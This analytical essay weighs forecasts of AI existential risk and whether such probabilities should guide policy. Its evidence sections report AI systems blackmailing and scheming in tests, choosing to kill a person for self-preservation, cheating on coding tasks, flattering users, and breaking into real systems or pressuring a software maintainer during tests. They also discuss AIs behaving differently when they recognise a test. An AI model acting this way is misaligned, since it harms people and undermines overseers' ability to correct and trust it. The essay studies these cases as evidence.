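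The Olympiad result shows the same thing. The experts had given it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so an observer should now trust the experts' views about the pace of AI, relative to the superforecasters', nearly four times as much as before. But someone who expected AI progress to be fast and safe would have predicted a gold medal as confidently as someone who expected it to be fast and deadly, so the result doesn't favor either view.

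Speed could still affect d. If the skeptics spread their 30% chance of a very bad outcome evenly over a thousand years, the chance of one before 2100 would be about 2%. If the same events unfolded five times as fast, that chance would be nearly 12%. People would also have less time to notice problems and fix them. So evidence that things are moving faster should worry a skeptic whose low estimate depends on AI taking until 2450 to displace humanity. It gives less reason for worry to a skeptic who thinks AI will simply do as it is told.

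The forecasting panel shows that people can separate how much AI will change society from whether the change will be good. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its superforecasters raised their expectations of how much AI would change society by 2040, but nearly 70% of them still expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Lifland and colleagues are much more pessimistic because they add the premise that AI companies are not on track to align an AI capable of replacing the companies' own researchers.

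### Yudkowsky's record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked how much people should defer to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. But he thought Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

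Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought people would almost certainly misuse it, perhaps to destroy the planet. In 2001 his institute hoped to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a debate with Robin Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could then improve itself explosively. Garfinkel thinks the enormous computing power and data behind modern AI are strong evidence against that picture. He adds that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the arguments for it still had important gaps.

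Garfinkel said that he had picked unflattering examples from Yudkowsky's record, and that a full review would make it look better. In later reflections, he wrote that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might drop one, about whether theorems on rational choice can be used to predict how advanced AIs will behave. He also accepted that he had not adequately supported his overall claim about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's estimates, and that he should have defended it more explicitly or left it out. But he still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

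Some readers thought the early examples were unfair. One compared them to digging up a high-school essay, and pointed out that the 2001 forecast described itself as only a guess and that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his writing from that time. Garfinkel replied that most teenagers who write a silly essay don't go on to found an organization because of it. He also thought the nanotechnology forecast was strikingly similar to the current one about AI. He seems right that the earlier forecast is relevant, but a forecast from 1999 is weak evidence about how carefully Yudkowsky reasons a quarter-century later.

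The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection, writing that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still take his way of seeing the problem very seriously. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from having reliable probabilities. Reliable probabilities matter because someone deciding whether to work on AI or on pandemics needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

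### The skeptics' record

A list of Yudkowsky's mistakes doesn't show that pessimists are worse forecasters than skeptics, because one could compile a similar list for the skeptics. In the same debate, Hanson praised Cyc, an attempt to build intelligence by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. It now looks like a dead end. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By the following year, models were answering such questions correctly.

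In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan had ChatGPT take one of his exams and gave it a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and got an A. The track record also includes Cowen's 2023 remark that AI "doesn't think" and Smith's belief, from the same year, that language models could do little harm because they could only talk.

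The Olympiad question allows a more direct comparison, because several people gave probabilities in advance. In early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who is much less pessimistic, gave 8%. The superforecasters gave 2.3% later that year. Yudkowsky's forecast was the most accurate, though he also thought the result was unlikely.

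Yudkowsky's early mistakes were predicting powerful technology too soon, while the skeptics' more recent mistakes were predicting it too late. Both lists consist of errors that somebody selected, so neither shows how often the predictions were wrong. Measuring how often a person's confident predictions come true would require collecting all of them, including the dull ones that turned out to be correct, and very few public figures state their predictions clearly enough for that.

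These records are a good reason to distrust very confident predictions from either camp. If someone's 95% predictions have come true only 60% of the time, a listener should treat the next one as closer to 60% likely. But no entry on either list concerns what a superintelligence would do, since nobody has built one.

### Six lines of evidence

Barnett and colleagues think the case for doom is unfalsifiable in practice, which they consider a deeper problem than a poor track record. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it was wrong. They say it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence. But if the theory predicts nothing about the AIs that come before superintelligence, nobody can test it in practice.

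Online material accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six kinds of evidence from existing AIs:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, and left messages for itself in tests.
2. Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
4. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".
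5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is what one would expect if AIs have alien drives that mostly coincide with being helpful, and not if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues argue that everything on the list is a recognizably human failure, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behavior is rare.

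Recognizably human behavior can be dangerous, as the Hitler example shows. An AI with ordinary human vices and far greater power than any human could be catastrophic. Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, then AIs with similar morals should be too. That may be true, but many people would not accept superintelligent humans unless someone could choose which humans became superintelligent.

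### Testing a theory against its rivals

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares could say that no theory is testable by itself. Evidence supports one theory over another if it is more likely under the first than the second, as the philosopher Elliott Sober has argued about science in general. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the six items support "alien drives" until someone names an alternative.

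Suppose a person starts with equal confidence in three theories, then estimates how likely developers were to see failures like these by 2025 under each one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments.

| Theory | Chance of seeing such failures | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces alien drives | 60% | 33% | 52% |
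| Training produces roughly human drives, including bad ones | 50% | 33% | 43% |
| It is easy to make AIs nice | 5% | 33% | 4% |

The failures nearly rule out the third theory but barely help to choose between the first two. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the third and conclude that the evidence strongly favors theirs. Barnett and colleagues think the evidence fits the second better than the first. Choosing between those two requires a question on which they make different predictions, such as whether AIs also fail in ways that no person would. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the strange behavior that some specially constructed inputs produce. Barnett and colleagues answer that a superintelligence probably won't spend its time reading inputs designed to confuse it.

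The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest when it concerns chatbots' good behavior, which Yudkowsky and Soares largely discount. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

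The comparison works partly because office workers know from long experience that colleagues who bring cookies are almost never poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences. A closer comparison might be a new bank employee who handles small sums honestly. That record is some evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence about what the employee would do with access to the vault. The bank can learn more by arranging a tempting opportunity to steal, provided the employee doesn't realize it's a test.

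A theory that is compatible with every outcome can still lose credibility to one that makes more specific predictions. If one theory gives good and bad behavior a 50% chance each, and another gives good behavior a 90% chance, then each time an AI behaves well, the odds in favor of the second theory are multiplied by 1.8. So if Yudkowsky and Soares predict nothing in particular about today's AIs, their theory still loses ground when those AIs turn out to be helpful. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and have since said that their theory was compatible with both. If so, the theory should lose some credibility, though this would not refute it.

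### The forecast that iteration will keep AI safe

Barnett and colleagues make their own forecast that AI will become safer the way cars and planes did, with engineers building successive versions, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because people won't survive the first serious failure. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between "before" and "after" that point. They think AIs will pass through a stage when, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that during this stage people can "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct".

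They also have some evidence. Language models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released models, saw problems and fixed them, without first finding a general solution to alignment.

But it is not obvious what would count against this forecast. Iteration is working if the next model has fewer problems, but new problems would also fit the forecast, because iteration involves finding problems and fixing them. Unless Barnett and colleagues say which problems should disappear and by when, their forecast is compatible with everything short of a disaster, which is the complaint they make about Yudkowsky and Soares. Both sides also extrapolate from weak AIs to powerful ones. Barnett and colleagues have better data because they can point to improvements in real products, but those improvements happened in systems that couldn't effectively resist correction.

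One way to make the forecast testable is to ask how long the intermediate stage will last. Suppose developers need six months to find a serious problem, understand it and fix it. If the stage lasts ten years, they can do this about 20 times. In February, Lifland wrote that he expected the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence to take about two years, which would leave time for four attempts, while Kokotajlo expected about one year, which would leave time for two. AI might also speed up the repairs, but unless they are accelerating as much as AI progress, evidence that progress is accelerating is evidence against relying on iteration.

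### Two incidents from 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems several times during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

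A pessimist will notice that the models carried on despite those signs, and that a configuration error was enough to let them out. An optimist will notice that the models were doing what the testers had asked, that people found out, and that the company can now fix both the setup and the training. Someone who thinks training gives AIs alien drives and someone who thinks it gives them the faults of an overeager employee would both have expected something like this, so it shouldn't change either person's view much.

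The second case is more informative because the investigators ran a follow-up experiment. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. To test whether the model had done this because it thought the scenario was pretend, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. If that explanation were right, the model should have attacked less often, but it attacked just as often. The model may not have believed what it was told, but the result is still evidence against that explanation.

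The institute also reported that newer Claude models attacked less, which Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite as an example of iteration working. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. If the attack rate fell only in runs where the model mentioned a test, the drop would be weak evidence about how it behaves in the real world. An equally large drop in the other runs would be better evidence of progress.

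### Observations that would count against each view

Disputes like this one would be easier to judge if people said in advance what would change their minds. The table lists some observations that might, a few of which come from questions that participants in the 2023 study found informative.

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone | Researchers learn to predict from an AI's inner workings how it will act in unfamiliar situations, and the predictions hold for several generations of more capable models; AIs with real chances to gain power, and no sign that anyone is watching, leave them alone |
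| Developers will keep AI safe by fixing problems as they appear | A failure that developers had fixed returns in more capable models; behavior improves only in tests that the AI recognizes; an AI keeps running for weeks after its owners try to shut it down |
| The chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.1% | Independent evaluators confirm that an AI can copy itself to new computers and avoid shutdown; an AI does serious harm outside a laboratory while trying to gain power |
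| AI able to replace the best AI researchers will arrive in 2027 | At the end of 2028, leading companies still depend on human researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed development |

None of these observations would settle the disagreement, so it also matters how much people say they would change their views. One of the best questions that participants in the 2023 study came up with was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. But on average, they expected the best short-term questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

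An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a worried person gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance that the evaluators will find such abilities. That person would go up to 25% if the evaluators found them and down to 15% if they didn't. A skeptic gives a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and only a 5% chance that the evaluators will find the abilities, and would go up to 1% if they did and down to about 0.07% if they didn't. If both changed their estimates as they said they would, they would still disagree widely in 2030, whatever the evaluators found.

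The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk.

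## Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while forecasters still disagree about how dangerous it is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should leave forecasters' estimates of extinction risk out of those decisions. They do not object to such forecasts as academic research, or to private companies using them.

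### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so to those who reasonably disagree.
2. If it relies on a probability, it must therefore explain where the probability came from.
3. A forecaster can defend a probability with a record of similar cases, a theory from which to calculate it, or a record of good judgment.
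4. Nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
5. Nobody has a theory from which to calculate its probability.
6. Forecasters' personal judgments differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and nobody can measure their skill at forecasting such rare events.
7. So governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the strength of these probabilities.

Step 4 is a matter of degree. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. The collapse of the Soviet Union was more unusual, but forecasters could still compare it with other political upheavals. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is much less like any past event. They accept that history can offer general lessons about it, but they don't think history can supply a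 numerical probability.

Their example of a good theory comes from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody knows how to calculate either in this way.

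The remaining basis for extinction probabilities is personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. That compares the high end of one group with the low end of the other, whereas the medians differed by a factor of eight. But Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' written explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One explanation was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

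Steps 4 to 6 are mostly right about precise numbers, but a risk can be large even if nobody can estimate it precisely.

The first step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This is a good reason not to ban a religion, but governments often have to act on disputed forecasts, for example when they set interest rates or quarantine travelers. AI companies may also be exposing other people to a risk without their consent. A parent who thinks AI could kill her children might reasonably reject a policy of leaving the companies alone, just as a programmer might reasonably reject a ban. The principle therefore doesn't favor either policy unless one adds a further moral claim, which many liberals accept, that coercion by the state is worse than a danger the state fails to prevent.

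### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor support step 6 with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of getting the better score.

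The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the number is about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

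G's minimum forecast, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below ε. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is about ε²/4 with the logarithmic score and ε³/3 with the Brier score. The effect of luck on each forecaster's average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts. For the advantage to stand out from luck, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) with the logarithmic score or 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) with the Brier score. These rough figures leave out constants, which raise the first to about two billion, so Narayanan and Kapoor haven't exaggerated the difficulty.

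But nearly all of this luck comes from giving F and G different questions. F might get more events with a true probability near 50%, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, in which case F and G would have identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1%, and their scores would differ only on rarer events.

The average and variance of the difference between their scores on one question are then approximately:

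| Score | Average advantage to F | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ε²/4 | ε²/4 |
| Brier | ε³/3 | ε⁴/3 |

For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average advantage must be about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the mean difference. Squaring 1.645 gives 2.7, so

N ≈ 2.7 × variance / (average advantage)²

F and G would need about 11/ε² questions under the logarithmic score and about 8/ε² under the Brier score. If ε is 1%, that is about 108,000 and 81,000 questions, respectively.

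Of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%, and their average probability is 0.5%. G's forecasts imply that 10 of these events will happen, but on average only 5 will. G would match F only if about 10 happened, and the chance of that many or more is about 3%.

The organizers could do even better by asking only about rare events, since the other 99,000 questions don't help. The table gives rough numbers for different values of G's minimum.

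| G's lowest forecast | Different questions, logarithmic score | Different questions, Brier score | Same questions, either score | Same questions, all about events rarer than G's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 million | 1 trillion | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion | 1 billion billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Suppose forecaster G gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million. If G were right, about three of them would be expected to happen, but almost certainly none would. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

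Their practical point still holds, though. The 2022 tournament had far fewer than 1,000 questions about rare events. Even a forecaster who had answered 1,000 questions about floods and bank failures would have shown skill only at predicting those events, and that skill may not carry over to superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They conclude that someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. Reporting the average, about 0.5%, gives the best expected score. In a footnote, they accept this but suggest that the median, here 0.01%, may be closer to what people mean by their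 true belief. But as with the survey based on Carlsmith's premises, someone deciding whether to prepare for the danger needs the average.

### The same standard applied to its authors

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". A reader, Aryeh Englander, asked how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. He agreed that governments should favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if it is high.

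Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that it is possible to know which way a risk will move without knowing how big it is. A driver who has no idea of the chance of a crash tonight still knows that drinking would increase it. However, the effects of restricting AI may go in different directions depending on what kind of technology it turns out to be. Let s be the probability that AI would otherwise become powerful enough to escape human control. Suppose that restricting it would lower the risk of catastrophe by a in that case and raise it by b in the other, perhaps because fewer people could use good AI to defend themselves. Restrictions then increase the overall risk only if

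(1 − s) × b > s × a

If a is 20 percentage points and b is 0.1 percentage points, s has to be below about 0.5%. If a and b are equal, s only has to be below 50%. Either way, the claim about restrictions depends on a judgment about s, a and b, for which there is no reference class, tested theory or record of skill. By the standard in step 3, a government shouldn't rely on it.

The essay also treats possible biases in the estimates unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates might be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, the forecasting community overlaps with groups worried about extinction, and some people use a high P(doom) to show their commitment to the cause. In a footnote, they say there are also reasons why estimates might be too low, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out of the discussion.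 They argue that advocates use high estimates to justify restricting freedom, so "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". They add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

This is consistent as a rule about coercion, since it applies to anyone who wants to restrict anything, but it can't show that the estimates are inflated. An auditor who looks only for overstated profits can't tell whether the accounts as a whole overstate or understate them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that advocates of restrictions haven't made their case, but to say that the risk is probably lower than forecasters think, they would have to examine biases in both directions.

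They also say that anyone who trusts these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. That was a reasonable view in 2024, but the superforecasters in the same tournament turned out to have underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

### A defense of using numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, with or without numbers. Words such as "unlikely" mean very different things to different people, so a number at least makes clear what someone believes. She also thinks the details of the estimates matter less to policymakers than learning which events would be warning signs.

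She gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, one news outlet published an article saying that Russia would not invade, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. The invasion began on February 24. The example supports the use of probabilities, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasters have shown skill at geopolitics. Wars between neighbors have many precedents, and these forecasts could be checked within months.

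Another of Hickman's examples supports her case, though probably not in the way she intended. She imagines someone who puts the probability of AI extinction at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Hickman calls the increase tenfold, so she may have meant a rise to one in 100,000, which would be consistent. If the person had said only "very unlikely, but I'd worry more after a big cyberattack", nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

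So probabilities can help check someone's reasoning even when they are useless as measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay has an example. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her P(doom) of 15% as optimistic, they replied that the figure was about a thousand times too high to be called optimistic. If she hadn't given a number, they might have thought she agreed with them.

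### "AI as Normal Technology"

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader view in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades and under human control. They present the view that AI is normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

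"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's economic effects will be slow, because companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them and institutions have to adapt. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. The paper also predicts that people will keep control of important decisions, and that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. To the paper's credit, this last prediction is unusually easy to test.

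They don't attach probabilities to any of this, but say they are describing the "median outcome". A median is a claim about probability, because it puts half the probability on each side. It also leaves out the chance of catastrophe, which is what a government worried about catastrophe most needs to know. Two people could agree on the median while one puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 20%.

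Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where further observation wouldn't remove much of the uncertainty. This distinction helps show where research would be useful. But if nobody can get better measurements in time, a 2% chance calls for the same precautions whether it comes from poor measurements or from real randomness. Astronomers could keep watching YR4, but researchers may not get a comparably clear answer about superintelligence before somebody builds it.

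The main reason "AI as Normal Technology" gives for expecting misalignment to be manageable is that companies test technology before trusting it. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before giving it important work. This is a forecast about how organizations behave. It fits the history of self-driving cars fairly well, since Waymo was cautious and did better than its more aggressive rivals. It fits less well with the 2026 cybersecurity tests in which a setup mistake let Claude models break into real computer systems.

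Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that most people can accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They favor resilience, or improving society's ability to absorb shocks, over nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. They also argue that it would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

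Much of their list meets their own standard, including early warning systems, research on risks and protection for whistleblowers. The exception is their proposal that governments promote competition and the open release of AI models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing so "cautiously" and being ready to change course. That may be the right choice, but only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough, so the recommendation depends on a forecast. They also say that uncertainty about AI policies is "not just in magnitude but also in direction", which is hard to reconcile with their earlier confidence that restrictions would probably make things worse.

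They have since made both weaker and stronger claims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they say that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", and that their thesis is "as much a prescription as a prediction". But when people asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track".

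Critics find it suspicious that Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure about details but confident about the overall result. The same combination is no more contradictory here, but it needs evidence in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. METR's estimate in November 2026 that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research should therefore make them somewhat less confident, although speeding up human researchers is not the same as AI improving itself without them.

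### Who should carry the burden of proof

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it comes with a standard for how much evidence is enough. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing over a broken contract usually has to show only that their version is more likely than not. If a government leaves AI companies alone because their critics haven't met the burden, that doesn't show that AI is safe, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent.

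Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, does the same, calling their conclusion an extraordinary claim that requires "extraordinary evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on AI research, enforced by airstrikes if necessary, so it seems fair to demand a great deal of evidence. But the reviewer asks for much less when suggesting that AI "could create unprecedented prosperity". This claims only that such prosperity is possible, and if a possibility is enough to count in favor of AI, the possibility of catastrophe should count against it.

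The rule that governments should see harm before they regulate works well for encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use it to hide. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But the rule works badly for the ozone layer. As Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, so a government following the rule would have had to let the damage happen before acting.

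Others would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. In aviation, Lawfare notes, the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve a new airplane before it flies, and few passengers would want to change that. But the same rule would have required programmers to prove that encryption software wouldn't help criminals, which was impossible because it does help them. Nuclear power is also a problem for this rule. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a public backlash over safety is generally thought to have badly held it back in many countries. Where coal plants ran instead, people breathed the smoke, although nobody had required those plants to meet the same burden of proof.

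A third possibility is to put the burden of proof on whoever departs from the status quo. This rule is less neutral than it sounds, because people can disagree about what counts as a departure. Opponents of a ban on training larger models can say that the ban would change the law, while supporters can say that training the models would change the world. The rule also favors whoever moves first. Social media companies introduced algorithms to choose what people see before anyone knew what the effects would be. Once billions of people were using them, the algorithms were the status quo, and critics had to prove that they did harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulators were slow to act in this case and that the research remains inconclusive.

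By 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had a more flexible rule. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention extraordinary insofar as it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal democratic process. They think the justification should be stronger the more of these features an intervention has. They don't rule out precaution, and say that limiting access to advanced AI "might be helpful in the short run". They also accept that AI could put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk from hackers.

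This version passes the symmetry test better because it applies to any powerful technology and is supported by examples from outside AI. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The draft was precautionary and covered people who had no part in any bombing. The law that eventually passed applied only to those who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and most people would probably agree that this was better.

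A harder case would be a company about to release a free AI tool that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. An emergency order to stop the release would have all three features: it would come before any attack, fall on a company that wasn't planning one, and bypass the legislature. Most people would still want the government to issue it. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the justification here is strong enough to meet the high standard. But the government would have to show that an attack was reasonably likely and that other defenses, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, probably wouldn't stop it. Without a long record of similar attacks, the government would be relying on the kind of judgment that the 2024 essay told governments not to trust.

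### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues accuse the other side of selective standards. They think people who call for "evidence-based" AI policy often demand so much evidence that governments can't act, and that this makes the evidence harder to gather. They name Narayanan and Kapoor among those making such calls, along with politicians and investors. According to Transformer, many of the people who called for evidence-based policy in 2024 were critics of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. They implied that governments shouldn't address catastrophic risks until there was more evidence of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

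One of their complaints is that the available evidence is biased. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn much from the incident. Companies also fund much of the research on AI, and harms that are easy to measure get more attention.

They add that a good record can mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and they say this success contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. But even after nine successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of failure on the next flight. Someone who took the record seriously as evidence would have worried, so the mistake was to read too much into it rather than to rely on it.

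They also compare these calls to the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation by asking for more research. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Some recent statements about AI sound similar, but that doesn't make the arguments equally bad. By 1965, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on them. Nobody has comparable studies of superintelligence. The warnings about tobacco were also right, and an opponent could respond by citing Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine. The ozone layer is a better comparison for AI because scientists had to act on a prediction, although theirs was based on well-understood chemistry.

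Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals, such as making developers register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

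This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a reporting requirement because there isn't enough evidence of harm, but it doesn't apply very well to Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 they called for transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and used the phrase "evidence-seeking policies". Narayanan also joined other researchers that year in recommending that governments require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The remaining disagreement is mainly about substantive rules, and Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can justify waiting on those.

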